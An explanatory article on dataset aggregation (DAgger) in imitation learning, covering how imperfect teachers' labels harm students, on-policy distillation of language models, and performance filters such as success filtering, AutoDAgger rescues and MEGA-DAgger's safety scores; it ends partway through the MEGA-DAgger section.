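# Filtering a Teacher's Demonstrations by Performance in Dataset Aggregation: When to Trust and When to Reject an Expert's Labels

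## What is dataset aggregation, and why does it assume a good teacher?

Dataset aggregation (DAgger) is a method for imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from examples of the task done well, without a score for its own attempts. The program being trained is the *student*. The examples come from a *teacher*, which can be a person at a steering wheel, a hand-written controller, or a large neural network. Many papers call the teacher an "expert", but it need not be perfect. In DAgger, the student attempts the task, the teacher supplies the action it would have taken in each situation the student reached, and the student trains again on everything collected so far.

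The standard method treats all of those answers as correct, but real teachers make mistakes. To account for this, a *performance filter* accepts, rejects or down-weights the teacher's answers according to a measure of how well the teacher performs.

### Cloning a driver

A *policy* is a rule that turns a situation (or "state") into an action, or into probabilities over actions. The teacher's action in a situation is a *label*, and a sequence of labelled situations is a *demonstration*. The simplest way to imitate a teacher is *behaviour cloning*, in which the student learns from recorded demonstrations to predict the label from the situation, much as an image classifier learns to predict an object's name from a photograph.

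*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011), which introduced DAgger, used a racing game to show how copying recorded demonstrations can fail. A person steered a kart at fixed speed around a track, and a simple linear controller learned from those laps to choose the steering angle, five times a second, from a shrunken picture of the screen. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. If the controller steers slightly too wide at a bend, the kart may end up nearer the edge than the person ever took it, where the picture on the screen resembles nothing in the training data. The next steering angle is then little better than a guess and may carry the kart even further out. Recording more laps did not reduce the number of falls. The person's laps were nearly all alike, and hardly any contained a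 recovery.

This mismatch is called *covariate shift*. When the student acts alone, the situations it meets follow a different distribution from the ones it trained on. The same paper gives a second example, from a Super Mario game. The teacher always jumped over obstacles from a good distance, so the cloned student often stayed stuck once it was right up against one.

If a task lasts T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and a cloned student errs at rate ε in the teacher's own situations, drift can raise the student's total penalty above the teacher's by as much as T²ε. This is because the chance of a slip during the task is about Tε, and one slip can spoil up to T remaining steps. A lap of the kart track gave roughly 1,000 data points, so at one error per thousand steps the bound allows an extra penalty of about 1,000, the maximum for the whole lap.

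That is a worst case, and later work has narrowed the conditions under which it applies. In experiments, *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that cloning's error grew strongly with task length, while DAgger's grew less. But the results suggest that the underlying cause was more the students' limited ability to represent the teacher's policy than a shortage of data. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives a guarantee for DAgger that is, in many settings, weaker than the one for cloning with a suitable loss function.

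### The DAgger loop

DAgger's remedy is to collect labels where the student actually goes. It runs as follows.

1. The teacher performs the task, and a first student learns from the demonstrations by cloning.
2. Teacher and student then run the task together. At each step the teacher's action takes effect with probability β, the *mixing probability*, and the student's action takes effect otherwise.
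3. The teacher labels every situation visited in that run, including those in which the student was in control.
4. The new labels join the dataset. Nothing leaves it.
5. A new student trains on the whole dataset, and the loop returns to step 2 with a smaller β.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, the student that does best on validation data is the one to keep.

Dataset aggregation uses a mixing probability, β, because early students perform poorly. Without the teacher's help, they wander into situations that a better student will never see, and labels for those situations are mostly wasted. Ross and colleagues required only that the average of β over all rounds shrink towards zero. The simplest schedule, which gave the teacher full control in the first round and none afterwards, often worked best. In the Mario game, halving β each round did slightly better. The student travelled an average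 of 3,030 units per stage, compared with 2,980 under the simplest schedule, on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The teacher's occasional actions freed Mario when he was stuck, so the run produced more varied data. On the kart track, with one lap of new labels per round, the student almost never fell off after five rounds and never after fifteen.

### A guarantee measured from the teacher

The main theoretical result for DAgger is a ceiling on the student's cost:

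J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε + O(1)

J is the expected total cost of running a policy for the whole task, so lower is better, and T is again the number of steps. The error rate ε now means the rate at which the best available student, chosen with hindsight, disagrees with the teacher across the situations collected in all the rounds, which are largely ones the students reached themselves. u is the most that a single departure from the teacher's action can add to the cost of the rest of the task if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. O(1) is a remainder that does not grow with T, provided the number of rounds is large enough (roughly in proportion to uT).

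The term uTε comes from a thought experiment in which the student acts for the first few steps and the teacher for the rest, and the student then takes over one more step. The cost changes only if the two would have acted differently at that step, which happens at rate ε, and then it rises by at most u. After T such changes, the student performs the whole task. With 1,000 steps, one disagreement per thousand and u equal to 5, the extra cost is at most 5 plus the constant, compared with up to 1,000 for cloning.

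The guarantee is relative to the teacher's performance. If the teacher incurs a cost of 200 on the task, the guarantee in this example is 205 plus the constant, and a student that copied the teacher perfectly would also incur a cost of 200. The student might still do better by luck, but the training objective measures only agreement with the teacher. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), describes this as the ordinary aim of imitation, in which the student is not generally meant to outperform its expert.

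The teacher's quality enters the bound a second time through u. If the teacher can get the task back on course within a few steps, u stays small. Otherwise, u can be as large as T, and DAgger loses its advantage over cloning. The task matters too, since some mistakes are impossible to repair. *How To Guide Your Learner* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) points out that this recoverability condition often fails where mistakes are dangerous, and offers that failure as the reason DAgger did no better than cloning in its driving-simulator experiments.

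Early work on DAgger mostly assumed a good teacher. In the 2011 Mario experiments, the teacher was a near-optimal planning program with access to the game's internal state, so it could simulate the consequences of every move exactly. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) write that their teacher may or may not be optimal "but is assumed to be a good policy".

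When the teacher is human, DAgger's training loop can make the labels worse. A person labeling a student's driving turns a steering wheel that mostly does not move the car, and Zhang and Cho note that people drive badly without that feedback. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) saw DAgger students become unstable in later rounds of a simulated driving task, as β fell and the human had less control. They suspected that the car's apparent lag had made the labels worse, though they did not test this directly. If they are right, someone who drives well can still be a poor teacher under DAgger.

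### When to ask, and whether to believe the answer

Much of the work that followed DAgger concerns when to ask the teacher. Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger trains a second network to predict when the student's action will stray too far from the teacher's, and collects labels only then. EnsembleDAgger (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) trains several copies of the student and lets the student act only if the copies choose similar actions and their average is close to the teacher's action. In HG-DAgger, a human supervisor decides when to take control, and the system records labels only during those periods. AdapMen, by Liu and colleagues, brings in the teacher when the student's action appears worse than the teacher's by more than an adjustable margin, where both actions are valued as if the teacher will act from then on.

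The thresholds and gates in these rules assess the student, not the teacher. Every label the teacher gives enters the dataset at full weight, and any disagreement counts as the student's error. HG-DAgger comes closest to addressing label quality, since it gives the human uninterrupted control, which is intended to produce better labels, but it does not check them.

Deciding whether to trust the teacher's answer is separate from deciding when to ask for it, and requires evidence about the teacher. A filter might use the return the teacher earned (the total reward over a run), whether the teacher's actions led to a crash, or how often its answers pass a test. It then gives rejected labels a weight of zero and doubtful ones a weight between zero and one. MEGA-DAgger, for example, removes unsafe stretches from the demonstrations of several imperfect teachers. A system can make both decisions,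 but it needs a good rule for each, because a student that asks for help at the right moment still gains nothing from a wrong answer.

### The same loop for language models

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so it too has a policy. The situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. *Distillation* trains a student model to imitate a teacher model, which is usually larger. Traditionally, the student trains on answers that the teacher wrote, which is a kind of cloning. The student drifts as the kart did, because after an early mistake it has to continue a text that the teacher would not have written.

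*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) applied the DAgger idea to distillation, which it treated as imitation learning with a teacher that can be queried. In *on-policy distillation*, the student generates an answer, the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token at each position, and the student shifts its probabilities towards the teacher's before generating new answers. This label gives more information than a driver's steering angle because it can cover every token the teacher might have chosen.

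The usual measure of the gap between the two models is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. At one position s in the text it is

KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σₐ p_student(a | s) × [log p_student(a | s) − log p_teacher(a | s)]

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens a. In words: take each token the student might write, ask how much more likely the student is to write it than the teacher, on a logarithmic scale, and average the results according to the student's own probabilities. The penalty is heavy where the student favours a token that the teacher considers very unlikely, and it is zero when the two distributions match. Because a full sum over the vocabulary is expensive, implementations cut it down. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) keeps the 16 tokens that the student rates highest, and Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a practical guide to the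 method, uses only the token that the student actually wrote.

The loss does not depend on whether the teacher is right. Suppose only two tokens are possible, the student gives each 50%, and the teacher gives the first 99% and the second 1%. The loss is about 1.6, and training pushes the student towards the first token even if that token is wrong. Thinking Machines Lab calls the measure "unhackable" because a low value always means behaviour that is desirable "from the teacher model's point of view", but if the teacher is unreliable, that behaviour can still be wrong. Even a good teacher's labels assess only the next step. In one of the lab's examples, a student treats a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as pure arithmetic and does not account for the ice melting. The teacher's probabilities penalise the phrases that led the student astray, but hardly penalise the wrong final answer,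 because it follows predictably from the earlier text.

On-policy distillation closely resembles DAgger, but it normally trains on fresh text instead of keeping a growing dataset, and its loss is also different. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) showed that DAgger's supervised step corresponds to the forward divergence, which averages over the tokens the teacher would write. The reverse divergence acts more like reinforcement learning, with a reward at every token equal to the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. It tends to concentrate the student on the teacher's most probable continuations, while the forward divergence spreads it over everything the teacher might write. In the paper's experiments on mathematical problems, training on student-written text beat training on teacher-written text by 1.8 points of accuracy on average, and by 3.55 points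 when the training texts ran to 4,096 tokens. The larger gain on longer texts is consistent with drift being the problem.

Both divergences use the teacher's probabilities as the target, and the standard method applies them to every prompt. *Verify Before You Distill* (AllSpark Team, 2026) describes one exception, a system that tests the teacher on each prompt before accepting its labels.

Researchers have also returned to the original form of DAgger to train language models that work as agents over many turns. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained small models to repair software, with teacher and student taking turns at random and the teacher's share shrinking over time. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming issues, their students with 4 and 8 billion parameters solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the tasks, 3.9 and 3.6 points better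 than on-policy distillation. They used software tests to screen out the teacher's failed runs for the cloning baseline, but gave every label in the DAgger version a weight of one. The teacher's own runs are easy to screen because the final code either passes the tests or fails them. When the student is in control, the teacher's proposed action is added to the dataset without being carried out, so no result shows whether it would have worked.

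## What happens to a student trained on wrong labels?

The harm from wrong labels depends on their pattern as well as their number. Two teachers may both be right 80% of the time, one slipping now and then and the other misjudging one kind of bend. A student can outgrow the slips but will copy the misjudgement. Labels that are all good actions can still do harm if they conflict with each other. A teacher who performs the task well may also give poor labels because of the labelling procedure.

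### Random slips and systematic errors

Suppose a student must choose between left and right, and the dataset holds five labels for situations so alike that the student cannot tell them apart. Each label is right with probability 0.8, independently of the others. A student that takes the more common action is right whenever at least three of the five labels are right, which has probability

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 ≈ 0.942

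With nine labels, the figure is 0.980. If a task needs ten correct decisions in a row, the teacher succeeds in about 11% of attempts, and the student trained on five labels per situation succeeds in about 55%.

Now suppose the teacher is always right in four fifths of situations and always wrong in a particular fifth. Its overall accuracy is still 0.8. In the bad fifth all five labels agree on the wrong action, the student learns it, and five thousand labels would teach the same thing. Nothing in the labels gives the error away, so a filter needs outside evidence, such as a crash. (MEGA-DAgger's racing experiments test a filter on deliberately faulty teachers.)

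Many real teachers fall between these cases. If a teacher is right only 40% of the time in a hard situation, a majority of five labels is right only 32% of the time, because a majority vote favors whatever the teacher usually does. The benefit of pooling labels also depends on how the student chooses its actions. If the teacher is right 80% of the time, a student that picks each action as often as the teacher did will also be right 80% of the time, however many labels it has seen.

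In practice, random noise can ruin a student long before it averages out. In *From Action Labels to Sets*, Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2025) used a scripted teacher to correct students on four simulated robot tasks, over 160 episodes per run. They either added random noise to the corrections, with a standard deviation of about 70% of the gap between the student's action and the teacher's, or turned each correction 45° away from the right direction. Students trained with HG-DAgger, which copies the teacher's corrections, succeeded in 77.6% of test runs with accurate labels, 17.2% with random noise and 27.5% with turned corrections. The damage varied widely between tasks. Under random noise, success fell from 99.0% to 2.8% at picking up a can, but only from 71.0% to 59.8% at pushing a T-shaped block into place.

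The remedy in that paper keeps every label but treats each correction as a region of acceptable actions around the teacher's action, rather than an exact target. The version with circular regions succeeded in 97.4% of runs with accurate labels and 93.3% of runs with random noise.

### Two good actions, one bad average

A driver with an obstacle dead ahead can pass it on either side. If half the labels are 30° left and half are 30° right, the steering angle with the smallest average squared error is 0°, which is straight ahead. A network that outputs one action per situation and is trained to minimize this error will learn to drive into the obstacle.

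Robot arms face the same problem when they can grasp an object from the left or the right. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) compared people's corrections with the policies their robots finally learned. Both succeeded about 70–80% of the time but favoured different actions in the same situations. The paper's explanation is that the task had several solutions and the people could not see which one the robot was pursuing.

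A more flexible student can keep both options apart. A diffusion policy, for example, generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, so it can produce either the left grasp or the right one. On a task of fitting a square nut over a peg, Li and colleagues found that a diffusion policy trained on accurate labels succeeded in 95.3% of runs, against 42.0% for HG-DAgger's simpler network. But this flexibility also lets a student memorise noisy labels, and with random noise the diffusion policy's success on this task fell to zero. Li and colleagues expect simple networks to be more robust because they average several labels, yet HG-DAgger's success on the same task also fell, to 6.0%. Across all four tasks, the diffusion policy still did better overall with noisy labels, at 34.0% against 17.2%.

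A performance filter does little to resolve conflicts of this kind, because a driver who always passes on the left and a driver who always passes on the right both score well. Filtering helps more when the teachers are imperfect as well as different. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation*, a 2026 review, notes that when different imperfect experts give several labels for one state, those labels need to be combined or filtered to avoid making the student worse.

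### Experiments with inconsistent and mixed teachers

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, studied a teacher that was inconsistent with itself, though the teacher was consistent in most of their experiments. Their method, EIL, learns from the teacher's takeovers, as HG-DAgger does, but also treats periods without a takeover as evidence that the student was doing well enough. To create the inconsistent teacher, they used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to drive in CarRacing, a simple racing game. They used the network's value estimates to choose the teacher's actions and to decide when it should take over. They shrank the picture to 8 by 8 pixels and allowed three steering actions. The student received the eight features that the teacher's network had computed and learned only the 27 weights and biases of an output layer.

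The teacher often gave very different values to situations that looked alike, so it left the student alone in some bad positions and took over in some good ones. Students trained with EIL and HG-DAgger learned faster than the DAgger student at first, but then both stopped improving, which the authors attribute to the teacher. The students probably did not lack capacity, because their output layer had the same form as the teacher's and could in principle have matched it exactly. However, the authors did not run a consistent teacher on the same track for comparison. Much of the inconsistency was also in when the teacher took over, so the experiment does not show how much harm came from wrong actions.

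In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) give clearer numbers on mixed teachers, though they used recorded demonstrations rather than DAgger. They trained policies by reinforcement learning to move simulated bodies, and saved each policy early in training and again at the end. The early version supplied the poor actions and the final version the good ones. A half-trained policy is wrong in consistent ways, so its errors are more realistic than random actions. From these actions they built six artificial demonstrators with 5,000 samples each. The share of good samples ranged from 10% to 90% across the six in one test, with an average of 50%, and from 5% to 15% in the other, with an average of 10%.

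The table gives average returns, where higher is better. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) has a student practise in the simulator until a second network cannot distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations. The GAIL columns come from the half-good test.

| Simulated body | Final policy | Early policy | Cloning, half good | Cloning, a tenth good | GAIL, all samples | GAIL, good samples only |
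|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6,766 | 1,266 | 1,342 | 1,473 | 1,387 | 5,660 |
| HalfCheetah | 15,948 | 4,030 | 2,318 | 3,754 | 3,036 | 9,278 |
| Swimmer | 340 | 42 | 21 | 28 | 77 | 294 |
| Walker2d | 5,639 | 554 | 308 | 437 | 949 | 3,703 |

When half the samples were good, cloned students did worse than the early policy on three of the four bodies and barely better on the fourth. They also scored lower than students trained on data that were only a tenth good, but that difference is large compared with the variation between runs only for HalfCheetah. Averaging two incompatible ways of walking would produce this pattern, but the study does not test that explanation.

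The last two columns show how much a perfect filter would help in this experiment. Removing every poor sample raised GAIL's return three- to fourfold, and the gain was similar or larger when that meant removing nine tenths of the samples. These figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because a real filter has to estimate which samples are poor and human demonstrators are not mixtures of two fixed policies.

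### When the procedure spoils the labels

Kelly and colleagues suspected that apparent lag had spoiled their DAgger labels, and they describe how that could happen. A driver who feels the car respond late, or only in part, turns the wheel further than necessary. The car then overshoots and the driver overcorrects the other way, much as pilots can set an aircraft oscillating while trying to steady it. Switching between two controllers can also make a vehicle unstable even when each would be stable alone. In their DAgger runs, the human's share of control fell from 85% of steps in the first round to about 44% in the fifth. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, a 2026 paper, also states that constant switching makes it hard for experts to give good corrections.

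Direct evidence is limited. On a real car, the HG-DAgger student's steering angles were 21% closer to a human's than the DAgger student's were, by a measure of how much two distributions overlap. The authors caution that they had little test data from the vehicle, and the comparison concerns the students' driving, not the labels.

Giving the person full control distorts the data in a different way, because people take over mainly when something has gone wrong. Spencer and colleagues trained a one-tenth-scale car to take a right turn and found that the HG-DAgger student learned to avoid collisions but weaved from side to side. On their measure of jerkiness, it scored 0.0217, compared with 0.0114 for the human driver and 0.0135 for EIL, which also learned from the smooth stretches between takeovers. The HG-DAgger dataset consisted largely of sharp recoveries, which may each have been the right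 action at the time but together misrepresented how to drive.

People's corrections can also be poor. Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight people familiar with controlling robots remotely supervise a simulated arm on three tasks. The researchers scored each action by estimating how many steps the robot would need to reach the goal afterward and dividing that by the number needed after the best action. A perfect action scores 1, and worse actions score higher. The average was 1.91 for human demonstrations and 3.16 for corrections made during takeovers. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended further from the goal than it began. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 52–70% of corrections, depending on the person.

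These grades come from one trained reference policy, which is defined as optimal, so a person who tries a different but workable grasp will look worse than they are. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that uninterrupted control is enough to guarantee good labels.

A related problem arises in on-policy distillation of language models, where the teacher must evaluate text that it would not have written. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, a 2026 study, tested four teachers of varying ability on one small student and found that the highest-scoring teacher was the least effective. Teachers were more effective when their token probabilities distinguished the student's correct answers from its incorrect ones.

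### Why a bad label lasts

DAgger keeps every label, so in a run of ten rounds, a label from the first round enters all ten training sets. Suppose a tired teacher mislabels 300 of the first 1,000 situations and none of the next 9,000. Only 3% of the final dataset is wrong, but the first student performed poorly and reached situations that later students seldom reach, so most of the correct labels are for other situations. If the 300 errors all concern one kind of early situation, there are too few correct labels to outweigh them, and the tenth student will still make the same mistake if it reaches that kind of situation.

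A wrong label also affects the data collected afterward. The student acts on it and reaches new situations, which the teacher then has to label. If the teacher handles those situations well, the new labels will at least show the student how to recover. Otherwise, the teacher will add more wrong labels.

Even accurate corrections can become outdated. Some systems let a person indicate only a direction, such as "further left", and store the student's current action plus a small step in that direction as the new target. Once the student has improved beyond that target, training on the old label pulls it back. Systems that use such corrections often keep only the recent ones. Li and colleagues found that a diffusion policy succeeded in only 1.5% of runs when trained to treat accurate directional corrections as exact targets. D-COACH, a method designed for directional corrections, reached 39.3%,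 and a version of their own method that accepts a range of actions in the indicated direction reached 93.3%.

Spencer and colleagues point out that small updates on each new batch, without a stored dataset, can also satisfy the mathematical conditions behind DAgger-style guarantees. The influence of an isolated error can then fade. A systematic error does not fade, because the teacher repeats it in every batch, as also happens in on-policy distillation on fresh text.

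### How a language model picks up its teacher's mistakes

With language models, researchers can plant an error in the teacher at a known rate and measure how much of it the student picks up. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to end a list one item early in about a fifth of their outputs. The students almost never made this error before distillation. After 42 steps of on-policy distillation with the forward divergence, their error rate rose by 13 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model. With the reverse divergence and the same teachers, prompts and learning rate, it rose by less than 0.05 points.

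The difference comes from how strongly each loss pushes on a token that the student rarely writes. Let q be the teacher's probability of making the error and p the student's. The push on the student's log-odds of making the error, log[p/(1 − p)], is proportional to

- forward divergence: q − p
- reverse divergence: p(1 − p) × (log[q/(1 − q)] − log[p/(1 − p)])

When q is 0.2 and p is 0.0007, the forward push is about fifty times stronger than the reverse push. As p approaches zero, the reverse push vanishes, so a student hardly learns an error it never tries. The formula predicts the direction of the results well, but not the speed of learning.

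The reverse divergence therefore keeps the student from learning some of the teacher's mistakes, even without a filter, but the protection is limited. After 210 training steps, the student had learned the error in three of eight runs with one model family. The protection is also weak when the student already makes the same mistake, even rarely. In that family, a student that initially made it in as few as 0.11% of its outputs reached at least half the teacher's error rate within the original 42 steps.

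Ordinary testing can miss the damage. Some students made the error about as often as the teacher when they sampled their answers, but produced almost perfect lists when they wrote the most probable token each time. This is the majority vote again, since an error with a probability of 0.2 is less probable than the correct token and isn't chosen. In two other model families, students made the error in this kind of test too.

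### When a student beats its teacher without a filter

Choosing the most probable action can make a student better than its teachers, as well as hide their mistakes. *Transcendence*, a 2024 study, trained chess models on human games, and some of the models played better than any of the players in their data, but only at low temperature, a setting that makes a model favour its most probable moves. If players blunder in different positions, the most common move in a position can be better than any one player's choice. This required diverse data, and *Transcendence* describes the gain as the removal of errors, with no evidence of new kinds of reasoning.

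As in the five-label example, the errors must differ from one label to the next, the right action must be the most common one, and the student must see enough similar situations to pool the labels. A systematic error makes a wrong action the most common one, and so does a blunder that all the teachers share.

A student can also surpass its teacher if it has another source of information. Teegavarapu and colleagues use human corrections as hints about what to try, while a reward for completing the task determines what the robot finally learns. They tested the method with simulated teachers of different quality. HG-DAgger was competitive when the teachers were perfect, and the method had its largest lead when the teachers succeeded only 42–58% of the time. A student that learns from reward may eventually overtake its teacher, after which even the teacher's best labels can hold it back.

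## How can a filter cut bad stretches out of a demonstration?

The simplest performance filter keeps the labels from runs that end well and drops the rest. But in dataset aggregation, the student usually controls part of the run, so the ending may reflect its actions as much as the teacher's.

### Whose result is it?

If a student steers a car at a wall and the teacher takes over half a metre away, the car may still hit the wall even if the teacher gives the best possible labels. While the student is in control, the teacher's labels are only proposals, so a run can also end well even if every label was wrong.

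*TILDE* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how the timing of a takeover affects the teacher's success. The teacher, a large robot-control model, took over when a student got stuck on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks for a robot arm. It finished 55.1% of the tasks when it took over at the moment the system chose, 77.9% when it took over 50 steps earlier, and 43.0% when it took over 50 steps later. Each figure comes from about 136 episodes. The same teacher could therefore pass or fail a filter depending on how much trouble the student was already in.

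A filter can let the teacher finish the task before judging the result, although that result still depends on where the student left off. It can also score only the stretches in which the teacher had control, but this requires a score for each moment, not just for the ending. Testing the teacher alone removes the student's influence, but it covers only the situations the teacher reaches, and DAgger needs labels for the ones the student reaches. A solo test would also miss any harm from shared control, which Kelly and colleagues designed HG-DAgger to avoid.

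### Why a student can beat the teacher it copies

Keeping only the successes can produce a student that succeeds more often than its teacher. Consider a task with a single decision. The teacher chooses action a with probability π(a), and that action succeeds with probability q(a). The teacher's overall success rate is

m = Σₐ π(a) q(a)

Among the successful runs, the share of action a is

π₊(a) = π(a) q(a) / m

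A student that reproduces those shares succeeds at the rate

Σₐ π₊(a) q(a) = Σₐ π(a) q(a)² / m = m + Var(q) / m

Var(q) is the variance of the success probability over the teacher's choices. The last step holds because the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance.

Suppose the teacher picks two actions equally often, and they succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3. In 1,000 runs, the first action succeeds about 450 times and the second about 150 times, so the teacher's success rate is 0.60. The first action makes up three quarters of the 600 runs that the filter keeps. A student that copies those proportions succeeds at a rate of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75, a gain of 0.15. The formula gives the same gain, since the variance is 0.09 and 0.09 / 0.60 = 0.15.

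Filtering can also change which action is the most common. If the teacher picked the better action only 30% of the time, a student that always takes the most common label would choose the worse action and succeed 30% of the time, even with more unfiltered labels. Filtering leaves 270 labels for the better action and 210 for the worse one per 1,000 runs, so the student switches and succeeds 90% of the time.

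Researchers already use this kind of selection widely, for example when they fine-tune a language model on its own correct answers. Russo (2026) derived its general effect in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*. In a single decision, the relative gain is the variance divided by the squared mean, which is 0.25 in the example. In a task of many steps, the chance of success from each situation rises by at least that situation's corresponding figure. Selecting successes therefore can't make a policy worse, as long as the student copies the selected actions exactly.

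However, filtering may do very little. In one of Russo's examples, two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Filtering raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible improvement. The gain depends on the teacher trying different actions in the same situation. If the teacher always makes the same choice there, the variance in success rate between its actions is zero. Filtering then keeps that choice if it sometimes works and leaves no label if it never does.

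Repeating the selection increases the gain. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, proved that, for a broad class of tasks, repeated selection converges to the best performance achievable with only the actions that the starting policy already takes. In the example with success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the overall rate rises from 0.60 to 0.75, then 0.84, then 0.88, and approaches 0.9. But each round needs new runs by the improved policy. Filtering new runs from the same fixed teacher gives 0.75 again, so the improvement stops after one round unless the student's own successful runs also enter the dataset.

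When a task gives a score instead of success or failure, the filter can weight each label by the return that followed it. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) shows that this weighting multiplies each action's probability by its expected return and rescales the results to sum to one, just as the success filter does with q(a). The result depends on the score's zero point. Adding 1 to every return in the example changes the weights from 0.9 and 0.3 to 1.9 and 1.3, which lowers the better action's share from 75% to 59%.

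### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes that each run is judged correctly, that there is plenty of data, and that the student can see whatever the teacher's choice depended on. Suppose a driver brakes late on dry roads and early on wet ones, and crashes more often in the wet. Removing the crashes leaves a disproportionate share of late braking in the data. If the student's camera does not show whether the road is wet, the student may learn to brake late everywhere.

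Luck causes another problem in tasks with many steps, because the successful runs contain too many situations that followed good luck. Russo notes that a student can copy the actions in those runs but not the luck, so it will often meet situations for which it has fewer labels. The problem doesn't affect text generation, where adding a given token to a text always has the same result.

Even without luck, small copying errors can erase the gain. In such a deterministic task, Russo's bound allows the student's success rate to differ from the ideal by up to √(Δ/2), where Δ is the excess training loss per run. With an excess of 0.045, the bound allows the student to lose the whole gain of 15 percentage points.

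The derivation also assumes that the teacher's label was the action that took effect, which is often untrue in DAgger. Suppose the teacher's action takes effect with probability β, and the student otherwise acts and succeeds with probability v. A run in which the teacher's label was a then succeeds with probability βq(a) + (1 − β)v. If the filter keeps every label from successful runs, the gain becomes

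β Var(q) / (βm + (1 − β)v)

With β = 0.5 and v = 0.6, the success rate in the example rises only from 0.60 to 0.675, half the original gain. When β is zero, the outcome carries no information about the label, so there is no gain. Keeping only the labels that took effect restores the full gain.

### Letting the teacher finish the task

AutoDAgger, the data-collection system in *TILDE*, judges the teacher by whether it can rescue a run. The student starts the task, and a separate model uses the camera images to estimate how far the task has progressed and the probability that it is complete. If progress stalls for a set time and the task does not appear complete, the teacher takes control and tries to finish. The system accepts the rescue once the estimated probability of success has stayed above a threshold for long enough. If the rescue fails, the system discards the whole episode, including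 the part the student controlled.

After a successful rescue, the system keeps both the student's part and the teacher's part. In the teacher's part, the student learns from the actions the teacher carried out and from the teacher's predictions for the same situations. In its own part, the student learns only from what the teacher would have done. The success is weaker evidence for these labels, because it shows that the teacher could recover from the point of takeover, not that its earlier proposals would have worked.

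Lu and colleagues tested the system on three tasks with real robot arms. The teacher was a pretrained robot-control model, and the student had the same architecture but no earlier training on robot actions. The scores in the table are out of 100 and include partial credit for completing parts of a task.

| Task | Successful rescues | Student, human demonstrations only | Student, plus 30 episodes | Student, plus 90 episodes | Teacher |
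|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a dishcloth | 73.3% | 20.8 | 63.9 | 77.8 | 87.5 |
| Putting pens in a cup | 66.7% | 37.0 | 80.6 | 86.1 | 87.0 |
| Putting a drink in a box | 90.0% | 16.7 | 69.2 | 75.0 | 79.2 |

The filter rejected between a tenth and a third of the rescues, depending on the task. Even so, AutoDAgger collected usable episodes 1.5 to 2 times as fast as HG-DAgger with a human operator, counting the time spent on failures. The gains in the table come from the extra data and the teacher's labels as well as the filter. No student in the main experiments was trained with the failed rescues included, so those experiments do not show how much the filter contributed.

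There is some evidence that labels are more useful when the teacher carries them out. Lu and colleagues set up 12 situations in which the folding task had already gone wrong. A student trained on teacher labels for its own runs, but not on the teacher's rescues, recovered from 5. A student also trained on the rescues recovered from 8, and the teacher recovered from 9. The sample is small, and the better student also had more training data.

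The filter depends on a model that estimates success. In a simulated test with 200 episodes, the system missed one of the student's 125 failures and flagged 12 successful episodes as failures. That test covered the student's runs, but the filter also uses the model to determine whether a rescue succeeded. An error there would admit a failed episode or discard a good one.

A higher rescue rate also did not mean more useful data. In the LIBERO-10 experiment, the teacher succeeded most often when it took control 50 steps before the moment the system chose, but the student trained on those episodes succeeded only 75.8% of the time. With the same amount of data, a student trained on episodes where the teacher waited until the system detected a failure succeeded 80.8% of the time. Lu and colleagues explain that early rescues add little because they look much like the original demonstrations. The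 teacher's success can therefore show that a label was adequate, but not that the student needed it.

### Cutting at the first sign of danger

Discarding a whole episode wastes good data if only a few seconds were bad. *MEGA-DAgger* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents a method, developed for autonomous racing, that removes a dangerous stretch and keeps the rest. Several imperfect teachers take turns supervising the student. As in HG-DAgger, the system records labels only when a teacher takes over, so the filter scores the teacher's own driving, although the student's driving determines where each takeover starts.

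The filter first calculates a safety margin from the position of the car and the nearest obstacle, which may be the other car or the edge of the track:

h = (x_car − x_obstacle)² + (y_car − y_obstacle)² − α²

Here α is the minimum safe distance, set to 0.42 in the experiments. The margin is positive when the car is farther away than α and negative when it is closer. The safety score at step t compares the next margin with the current one:

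σ_t = h_(t+1) − (1 − γ) h_t

The constant γ is greater than 0 and at most 1. A score of zero or more means the margin shrank by no more than the fraction γ in one step. This condition comes from control theory, where h is called a control barrier function. *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath, 2020) used it to restrict the actions a controller could plan. MEGA-DAgger applies it to actions the teacher has already taken.

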